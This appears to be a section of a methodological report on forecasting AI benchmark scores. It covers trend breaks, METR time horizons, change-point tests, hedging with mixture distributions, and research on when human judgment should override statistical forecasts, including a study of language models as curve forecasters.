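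None of the statistical methods could have predicted Minerva's scores on MATH. The benchmark had only one earlier record, so there was no trend over time to extend. A logit line through the scores of the two larger PaLM models reaches 50% only for a model about 900 times the size of the largest PaLM. Yet the smallest Minerva, with voting, scored nearly three times as high as the largest PaLM.

An attentive person could have predicted part of the result by the spring of 2022. Other researchers had already used voting to raise PaLM's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. OpenAI's public model davinci-002 also scored 19.1% on MATH when Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it, so the official record was well below what an existing model could do. The crowd that missed the result by 38 points had made its forecasts the previous September, before these clues were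 available.

After Minerva, fitted curves included the new score immediately but treated the jump as a steady rate of progress, so their forecasts for 2023 were 14 to 18 points too high. Steinhardt's group did better by asking which gains could be repeated. Voting across more attempts could add little, since 64 attempts already gave 97% of the accuracy of a much larger number. Gains from extra training on MATH problems couldn't simply be added to the rest, because that training helped PaLM significantly but didn't help Minerva.

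### Reasoning models from late 2024

OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and announced o3 that December. It trained both with reinforcement learning to produce long chains of reasoning, in which a model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. This training improves the model's attempts themselves, unlike majority voting, which only chooses among them.

The gains were uneven. On FrontierMath, o3 raised the record from 2% to about 25%, a gain of 2.8 on the logit scale, slightly larger than Minerva's on MATH. Progress on software and research tasks was more gradual. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts o3's time horizon at around 110 minutes, about twice that of the best model a few months earlier. It attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable, adapting better to mistakes and reasoning better.

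No curve could have predicted when these models would arrive. A trend in the capability index came closest to predicting their effect, which it slightly underestimated in the Rosetta Stone backtest. A curve fitted to training compute could not predict the change or represent it afterwards.

People reacted fastest, raising their survey forecasts for FrontierMath soon after the o3 announcement, though those forecasts ended up about 10 points too high. The index was slower because the Rosetta Stone method only includes models with scores on at least four benchmarks.

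People who expect a break can also overestimate its effect. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments that much more reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress in 2025, perhaps with time horizons of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2.3 hours, and progress so far that year had come without any very large jumps.

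### Choosing a window for METR's time horizon

METR's time horizons are a good test of how much past data to use in a fit, because the best window depends on whether an apparent speed-up is real. In March 2025, METR estimated a long-run doubling time of about 7 months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have shortened to 4 months in 2024.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model at the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put its horizon at about 50 minutes, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 56 minutes on the original tasks and 60 on a revised set, so an hour is a fair starting value. By January 2026, a forecaster could start from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours and choose among three windows.

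| Starting value | Data used for the pace | Doubling time | Forecast for 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, March 2025 | 2019 onward | 7 months | 7 hours |
| 1 hour, March 2025 | 2024 only | 4 months | 32 hours |
| 5.3 hours, November 2025 | 2019 onward | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 5.3 hours, November 2025 | 2023 onward | 131 days | 36 hours |
| 5.3 hours, November 2025 | 2024 onward | 89 days | 89 hours |

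Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In forecasts from March 2025, the short window was clearly better than the long-run trend, which was too low by a factor of almost four, or about 13 months of progress at that trend's pace. In forecasts from January 2026, the shortest window was the worst, at more than three times too high.

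The 27 hours comes from a different set of tasks, some much longer and more open-ended than before. METR could not have measured it reliably on the old set. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

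Still, a 7-month doubling time is hard to reconcile with the new result. The time horizon grew from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months, doubling every 4.2 months. Starting instead from the low or high end of METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (32 to 106 minutes) gives a doubling time of 3.5 or 5.1 months, respectively. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, treating human completion times as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

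Part of the speed-up in 2024 may come from the scale used to measure time horizons. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easy range in 2024. But this can't explain the rapid growth since March 2025, which started from a horizon of about an hour.

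The capability index gives a forecast that doesn't require choosing a window for horizons. With C for the index value, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

GPT-5 had an index value of 2.65 in August 2025. At the paper's pace of 0.55 a year, the frontier would reach 3.25 by September 2026, which converts to 27 hours. The exact match is lucky, since forecasts range from 18 to 44 hours across the paper's interval for the pace, and moving the date to mid-November raises the central forecast to 41 hours.

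### Rapid rises in 2025 and 2026

Three hard benchmarks have gone from almost no correct answers to high scores in less than two years.

| Benchmark | Early score | Recent score | Logit gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3%, May 2025 | 95.8%, November 2026 | 4.4 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1%, March 2026 | 79%, November 2026 | at least 8.9 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 5.7 |

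The early ARC scores come from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC Prize also measured GPT-6.2 Astra's 95.8%. The 79% comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), and QbitAI reported both Tier 4 scores.

All three rose much faster than MATH did across the Minerva jump, when MATH's logit gained 2.0 a year, but that doesn't necessarily mean three new breaks occurred. By December 2025 the Tier 4 record was 18.8%. A logit line through the two 2025 scores gives 77% for September 2026, well below the actual 97.6%. However, the 2025 scores come from the old version, where faulty problems limited scores to about 60%, and after rescaling, the same line gives 89%. If the first score is 2 points too high or too low, the forecast ranges from 81% to 96%, so most of the apparent acceleration could come from corrected problems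 and chance.

The first ARC-AGI-3 scores were all close to zero, so there was no trend to fit. A forecaster in March could only have used the growth rate from another benchmark. Even ARC-AGI-2's rate of 4.4 logits a year, which nobody knew at the time, would have led to a forecast of no more than 16% for November. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard setup in September, and the logit of the score was still rising by about 0.4 a month between then and November.

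### Detecting a break

The simplest check uses residuals, the differences between new results and the old trend. After a one-time jump they stay at about the same level, while after a change of slope they keep growing. The table extends the index's pace from before April 2024, which was 0.352 a year, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's value in October 2024. (GPT-6 Astra's value is a rough conversion from the newer ECI scale.)

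| Model | Release | Index | Old pace | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 2.03 | 0.25 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 2.15 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 2.26 | 0.39 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 3.32 | 2.64 | 0.68 |

In August 2025 this looked like a jump that had nearly finished, but a year later it looks more like a steeper slope. The first three residuals were too few to distinguish between the two.

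A change-point test asks whether two lines fit much better than one. If R₁ is the sum of squared residuals from a single line, R₂ is the sum from separate lines before and after a known break date, and n is the number of results, the test statistic is

F = ((R₁ − R₂) / 2) / (R₂ / (n − 4))

With ten results, R₁ = 1.2 and R₂ = 0.5, F is 4.2, below the usual 5% threshold of 5.1, even though the second line removes more than half of the squared error. If the analyst also searches for the best break date, the threshold has to be higher, because trying many dates makes a good fit by chance more likely.

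The Rosetta Stone paper tested a similar method on simulated data and counted a break when the pace at least doubled. With moderate noise, the method detected a real doubling within two or three months if all models sped up. But the false alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of a break and the method detects 90% of real ones, an alarm at the average false alarm rate raises the probability only to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.8 × 0.38) = 37%. In the real data, the pace increased 1.95-fold in April 2024, just below the paper's threshold.

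The trend may have broken again since October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this well.

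The public frontier doesn't yet show a doubling in the pace of progress. It gained 12 ECI points between December 2025 and September 2026, almost exactly its earlier pace. Anthropic could have accelerated while catching up with competitors, or its fastest progress could be in unreleased models.

### Hedging against the next break

Forecasters can guard against a change in pace by fitting trends to several time windows and combining the forecasts. Suppose a benchmark has eight half-yearly results on a straight logit line and the pace then doubles. After two more results, a fit to all ten gives a pace only 15% above the old one. A fit to the last four gives a pace 70% above the old one, but chance errors in the scores affect its slope about four times as much. For METR's horizons, the geometric mean of the two March 2025 forecasts is 15 hours, and that of the three January 2026 forecasts is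 39 hours. Neither mean is the best forecast available at the time, but both avoid the worst errors.

Forecasters can also hedge with a mixture of two distributions, one for a year with a break and one for a year without. Minerva and reasoning models were two clear breaks in a little over five years, or 0.38 a year. At that rate, a Poisson model gives a 32% chance of at least one break in the next year. This estimate is only a starting point, because it is based on just two events and most benchmarks were affected by only one of them.

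Take an imaginary benchmark at 40%, with a trend of 1 a year on the logit scale and a deadline in one year. Without a break, the forecast is a bell curve on that scale, centred on 0.595 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A break has a 30% probability, adds 1.5 to the centre and doubles the standard deviation. The combined probability of a score below any logit x is

0.7 × Φ((x − 0.595) / 0.4) + 0.3 × Φ((x − 2.095) / 0.8)

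where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The last row of the table corrects for breaks that the trend already includes.

| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of a score above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend only | 52% | 64% | 75% | 2% |
| Break added to the trend | 54% | 69% | 92% | 26% |
| Past breaks removed from the trend first | 43% | 59% | 88% | 19% |

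Allowing for a possible break in the trend raises the median forecast by only 5 points but the 90th percentile by 17. This difference matters much more to a safety team preparing for a high score than to someone who needs a single best guess.

The last row addresses the objection that long trends already contain paradigm changes, so a forecaster who allows for another one counts them twice. If breaks of this size happen in 30% of years, they contribute 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 a year to the average pace of 1. The pace in a year without a break is then 0.55, which lowers the median below the simple trend's.

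The objection is strongest for broad measures such as the capability index, whose trend had only a small error when reasoning models arrived. It is much weaker for a single benchmark such as MATH, whose trend included no earlier break. METR's 7-month trend covered models from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was still far too slow. A long trend stays accurate through new breaks only if they are about as frequent and as large as the old ones.

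The opposite mistake is to assume that the latest pace will last. *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of developers' computing budgets. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November 2026, so the slowdown hasn't appeared yet. If it does, a fit to recent results will be too high for the same reason that the MATH forecasts made after Minerva were.

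## Adjusting a statistical forecast by hand

People who fit a curve to a benchmark's scores often distrust the resulting forecast. They may know that a tester is about to change the rules, or simply feel that a forecast of 84% is too high. Psychologists and business forecasters have studied for decades whether people improve a formula's predictions by overriding them, and they have far more cases to learn from than benchmark forecasters do.

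### Formulas against clinicians

In the 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and a formula had predicted the same outcomes. In every one, the formula did at least as well as the experts, according to Grove and Meehl. (Meehl had originally counted one study as a win for the experts, but its statistics were faulty and it should have been a tie.)

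In one of the early studies, counselors and a formula each predicted the grades of college freshmen. The formula used only an aptitude score and the student's high school record. The counselors had this information as well as several more tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview with the student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades significantly worse.

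Grove later led a meta-analysis of 136 such studies, with full results published in 2000. The 1996 summary counts one method as more accurate only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly tied in 64. The eight had no obvious feature in common, so they don't identify a field where experts should trust their own judgment over a formula. Experience and training made little difference. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies, so extra information alone evidently doesn't improve judgment.

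### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. A forecaster should lower the estimate, because the equation has no variable for broken legs, which are too rare to show up in its data.

A broken leg is an unusually good reason to override a formula. Anyone can check it, it almost always keeps people at home, and hardly anything else about the professor could cancel its effect. Most reasons forecasters give are weaker. Suppose that adjusting for a valid reason removes 15 points of error and adjusting for a mistaken one adds 10. Adjusting then reduces error on average only if more than 40% of the reasons are valid. If one in four is valid, each adjustment adds almost 4 points of error on average.

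The FrontierMath audit is probably the clearest example among the benchmarks discussed here of a "broken leg", a fact that justifies overriding a statistical forecast. No curve through past scores could have revealed how many problems were faulty, and the notice of May 2026 made Epoch AI's projection of 70% on the old version very unlikely. It did not rule that score out, because models can sometimes pass a faulty item.

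The belief that developers would hide their best Cybench scores was a different kind of reason for adjusting the forecast, because nobody could check it or estimate how many points the adjustment should be.

### Sixty thousand sales forecasts

Companies usually forecast sales with software that produces a number for each product, which staff can then change. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies with actual sales. In three of the companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction.

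An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives more detail. Three of the companies were manufacturers that forecast monthly and adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly and adjusted about 10%. The table shows how often an adjustment moved the forecast in the right direction. "Small" means smaller than the median adjustment in that direction at the same company.

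| Adjustment | Manufacturers | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Small, upward | 55% | 36% |
| Large, upward | 74% | 61% |
| Small, downward | 63% | 77% |
| Large, downward | 79% | 82% |

An adjustment in the right direction can still make a forecast worse if it goes too far. The manufacturers' upward adjustments lowered the median error from 20% to 18% of actual sales but raised the mean error from 29% to 40%, so a minority of them must have been very bad. The retailer's upward adjustments raised the median error from 21% to 43%. Its staff often confused the sales forecast with the decision about how much to stock, and the researchers think this confusion explains much of the bias.

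Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, argue that many existing error measures are unsuitable for judging forecast adjustments on this kind of data. Percentage errors, for example, make mistaken upward adjustments look worse than mistaken downward ones. Forecasting 200 sales when the product sells 20 is an error of 900%, but forecasting 20 when it sells 200 is an error of only 90%. Measuring benchmark forecast errors in points avoids this problem.

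The 2006 paper also tested several remedies on held-out data. One halves every adjustment, and another cancels the smallest 50% of adjustments. A third uses a regression on earlier forecasts to weight the software's forecast and the adjustment. The table gives the mean percentage errors.

| Forecast | Manufacturers, upward | Retailer, upward | Manufacturers, downward | Retailer, downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
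| Software alone | 32.3 | 30.3 | 52.6 | 35.2 |
| Adjusted by staff | 42.5 | 47.7 | 29.8 | 23.6 |
| Adjustments halved | 38.1 | 38.5 | 49.3 | 27.8 |
| Smaller half cancelled | 45.1 | 47.3 | 36.0 | 27.0 |
| Weights from regression | 32.9 | 27.4 | 28.6 | 18.9 |

*Judgmental adjustments*, from the OTexts forecasting textbook, advises against small adjustments, but banning them didn't reduce the errors here. The worst upward adjustments were large, and the small downward ones were mostly right. Halving the adjustments helped only where staff tended to adjust too far. The regression did best overall because it could correct for each company's habits, but estimating those habits required hundreds of past adjustments.

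People also adjust without new information. Fildes and Goodwin, who later pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, say the reasons include a large error in the previous forecast and a bias toward optimism. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor, described in the 2006 paper, people kept adjusting even though a display showed that they were losing accuracy and money.

### What carries over to benchmarks

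The psychologists' results depend on formulas that predict many similar cases. A parole board can check a formula against thousands of prisoners, but a benchmark forecaster may have only three record scores, and somebody had to choose the curve, the window and the ceiling. A formula like that deserves less deference than Meehl's, and a person has more room to improve on it. Its weakness is also a reason to fix the formula itself. At the retailer, the software did worse than simply repeating the last week's sales, and some of the adjustments may have been attempts to compensate.

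Benchmark trends often break, so forecasters probably have good reason to override a statistical forecast more often with benchmarks than with sales. But such reasons are also easy to imagine. A forecaster who raises a forecast based on a long trend because "a new kind of model might arrive" may be adjusting for something the trend already includes.

The preference for downward adjustments probably doesn't apply to benchmarks. It arose because sales staff hoped to sell more, whereas benchmark forecasters have erred in both directions, far too low on MATH in 2021 and too high on SWE-bench Verified in 2025. The finding that larger adjustments help more fits the little evidence there is, which comes from only two questions. In July 2022, slowing the MATH trend by 14 points removed nearly all of Steinhardt's error, while the final changes of 2 and 3 points made both forecasts worse.

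The biggest difference is slow feedback. Suppose someone's adjustments reduce the error by 2 points on average, but the effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 8 points. It takes about 64 independent questions to distinguish this from no effect, because the standard error is then 8 / √64 = 1 point, half the average improvement. Five benchmarks a year may count as only 1.5 to 3 independent questions, so the forecaster would need between 21 and 43 years. Nobody can learn from their own experience at that rate whether their adjustments help, so forecasters have to pool their records or judge adjustments by the quality of the reasons for them.

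### Weighting two forecasts

Instead of adjusting the curve's number, a forecaster can average it with an independent human forecast. A benchmark score is a number, so the final forecast can fall between the two. Grove and Meehl criticize people who say they use both methods, but their example is a yes-or-no decision, in which a dean must admit or reject an applicant even when the formula favors admission and the committee opposes it.

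The economists Bates and Granger worked out the best weights in 1969. If two forecasts have no systematic bias, their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, then the weight on the first forecast should be

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and the second forecast gets 1 − w. This choice minimizes the variance of the combined error.

Suppose a crowd's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, a curve's have one of 12, and the correlation is 0.6. Then

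w = (144 − 72) / (100 + 144 − 144) = 72 / 100 = 0.72

so the crowd gets 72% of the weight and the curve 28%. If the crowd says 60% and the curve says 70%, the combined forecast is 62.8%. The standard deviation of its error is 9.6 points, hardly better than the crowd's 10. Equal weights would give 9.8. If the two errors were unrelated, the best combination would bring it down to 7.7.

Averaging forecasts helps little when their errors are correlated, as in the 2025 comparison, where the crowd's forecasts and the curve's were wrong in the same direction on all three benchmarks.

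| Benchmark | Crowd's error | Curve's error | Average forecast | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | +7.1 | +6.1 | 87.5% | +6.6 |
| Cybench | −20 | −16 | 64% | −18 |
| RE-Bench | −0.03 | −0.40 | 0.915 | −0.215 |

On RE-Bench, with errors again measured as a share of the ceiling, the average of the two forecasts missed by 12.5 points, halfway between the crowd's 9.6 and the curve's 15.4. Averaging protected against picking the worse forecast but cancelled none of the error. It would have worked better on MATH in June 2023, where Hypermind's crowd was 5.5 points too low and the straight line was 13.6 too high. Their average would have missed by about 4 points.

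The Bates–Granger formula is risky with so little data. If σ₁, σ₂ and ρ come from the three benchmarks in the table, the crowd gets a weight of 0.91. Without RE-Bench, the crowd's weight is −4.1 and the curve's is 5.1, so even a small disagreement between the two would produce an absurd forecast. Equal weights are safer until there are dozens of past errors to use.

Averaging also works best if the people haven't seen the curve. Staff at the four companies had seen the software's forecast before they changed it, so averaging the two only halved their adjustments. A forecaster who plans to average should collect the human forecasts before showing people the curve. Many people extrapolate on their own anyway, so their forecasts will still be somewhat correlated with it.

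### Language models that read about the experiment

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether context helps forecasters extrapolate a curve, with language models in place of human forecasters. The study used 682 real training runs of language models. Each forecaster saw the first 20% of a run's curve and predicted the rest. Curve-fitting programs got only the numbers, while the language models also got the run's settings, a description of the experiment and parts of its code.

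The researchers measured skill as 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the error from repeating the last value (persistence). A forecast with a skill of 0 is no better than persistence, and one with a skill of 1 is perfect. The table shows the best result of each kind.

| Training runs | Language model | Curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training (loss) | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning (loss) | 0.65 | 0.55 |
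| Reinforcement learning (mostly reward) | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs by the wider community | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The language models had a small lead on smooth loss curves and a large one on noisy reward curves. Only part of that lead came from the text they were given, which was a description of the run and its code. On reinforcement learning, this text raised Claude Opus 5's skill from 0.33 to 0.43, and that gain was a third of its advantage over the best curve fitter. On loss curves, the text sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. In a separate test on 200 runs, neither the description nor the code gave a consistent gain once the model had the curve and the numerical settings. The text rarely mentioned anything specific to the run.

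The results were very different when the models had information that the early curves lacked. The team trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that froze part of the network after the first 20% of training, too late for the early curves to show its effect. When told about the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Choosing whichever run had the lower loss at 20% was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the final loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116.

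This is a controlled example of a "broken leg", a definite fact that is missing from the curve and has a predictable effect. All 36 pairs test the same change, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. Claude was right in 73% of the 33 pairs that tested a second change, a different schedule for lowering the learning rate.

Examples of similar runs helped more than general descriptions. Adding the full curves of three related runs to the prompt reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39%. A curve-fitting program given the same three runs did about as well, with a skill of 0.82 against the language model's 0.80. So a forecaster who knows how similar benchmarks developed may do better to build that history into the statistical rule than to adjust the forecast by hand.

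A training curve is much smoother than a frontier score. The study's closest match to a frontier score is the best score an AI research agent has reached so far, which also stays flat for long stretches and then jumps. On individual agent runs, no forecaster beat simply repeating the last value, and the language models predicted gains that did not occur. Adding the task description and settings increased GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 27%. Context seems to help when it contains a specific fact about what will change, but it can make a forecast worse if it only gives the forecaster more to interpret.

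### A procedure for adjusting

1. Fix the mechanical forecast first. Save the data, the curve, the ceiling, the median and the interval, with the date, before looking for reasons to change them.

2. Look for named facts that the data don't contain. "The tester will raise the message limit on 1 July" qualifies, and "progress feels faster lately" doesn't. If a fact can go into the rule as data, such as a new record or an audited ceiling, rerun the rule and save both versions.

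3. Check that the fact is true, that its direction is clear and that the trend doesn't already include it. If any of these is doubtful, leave the median alone or give the fact a probability and mix two distributions.

4. Estimate the size from similar cases, preferably with two people working separately. Foresight's *When and How Should Statistical Forecasts be Judgmentally Adjusted?* recommends having more than one person estimate it, and breaking the problem into parts.

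5. Write down the size and the reason. Three of the four companies had software with a notes field, but staff used it so haphazardly that they couldn't explain their past adjustments. A fixed list of reasons, such as "test setup", "faulty items" and "announced model", makes later comparison easier.

6. Keep both forecasts, each with its own interval, and don't let a decision change either number. A safety team that wants to prepare for a high score should read off a high percentile instead of raising the median, or it will repeat the retailer's mistake.

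7. Score both forecasts under the same rule when the question resolves. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, give the usual name for the improvement, "forecast value added".

Suppose the curve gives 64%, with an 80% interval of 52% to 75%. The tester then announces a better setup, and three current models gain an average of 0.5 on the logit scale when retested. Adding 0.5 to the forecast's logit gives 75%, and the interval becomes 64% to 83%. The forecaster widens it to 62% to 85% because the gain may differ for a stronger model. If the final score is 72%, the mechanical forecast missed by 8 points and the adjusted one by 3, so the adjustment reduced the error by 5 points.

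After a few years, the records can also show whether the adjustments tend to be the right size. With a for each adjustment and e for the result minus the mechanical forecast,

k = Σae / Σa²

is the share of each adjustment that would have worked best. If the adjustments were +10, −8 and +5 and the values of e were +6, −10 and −3, k is 125 / 189 = 0.66, so adjustments two-thirds as large would have done better. A negative k means they mostly went in the wrong direction. Three cases are far too few to justify changing anything, which is another reason for forecasters to share their records.
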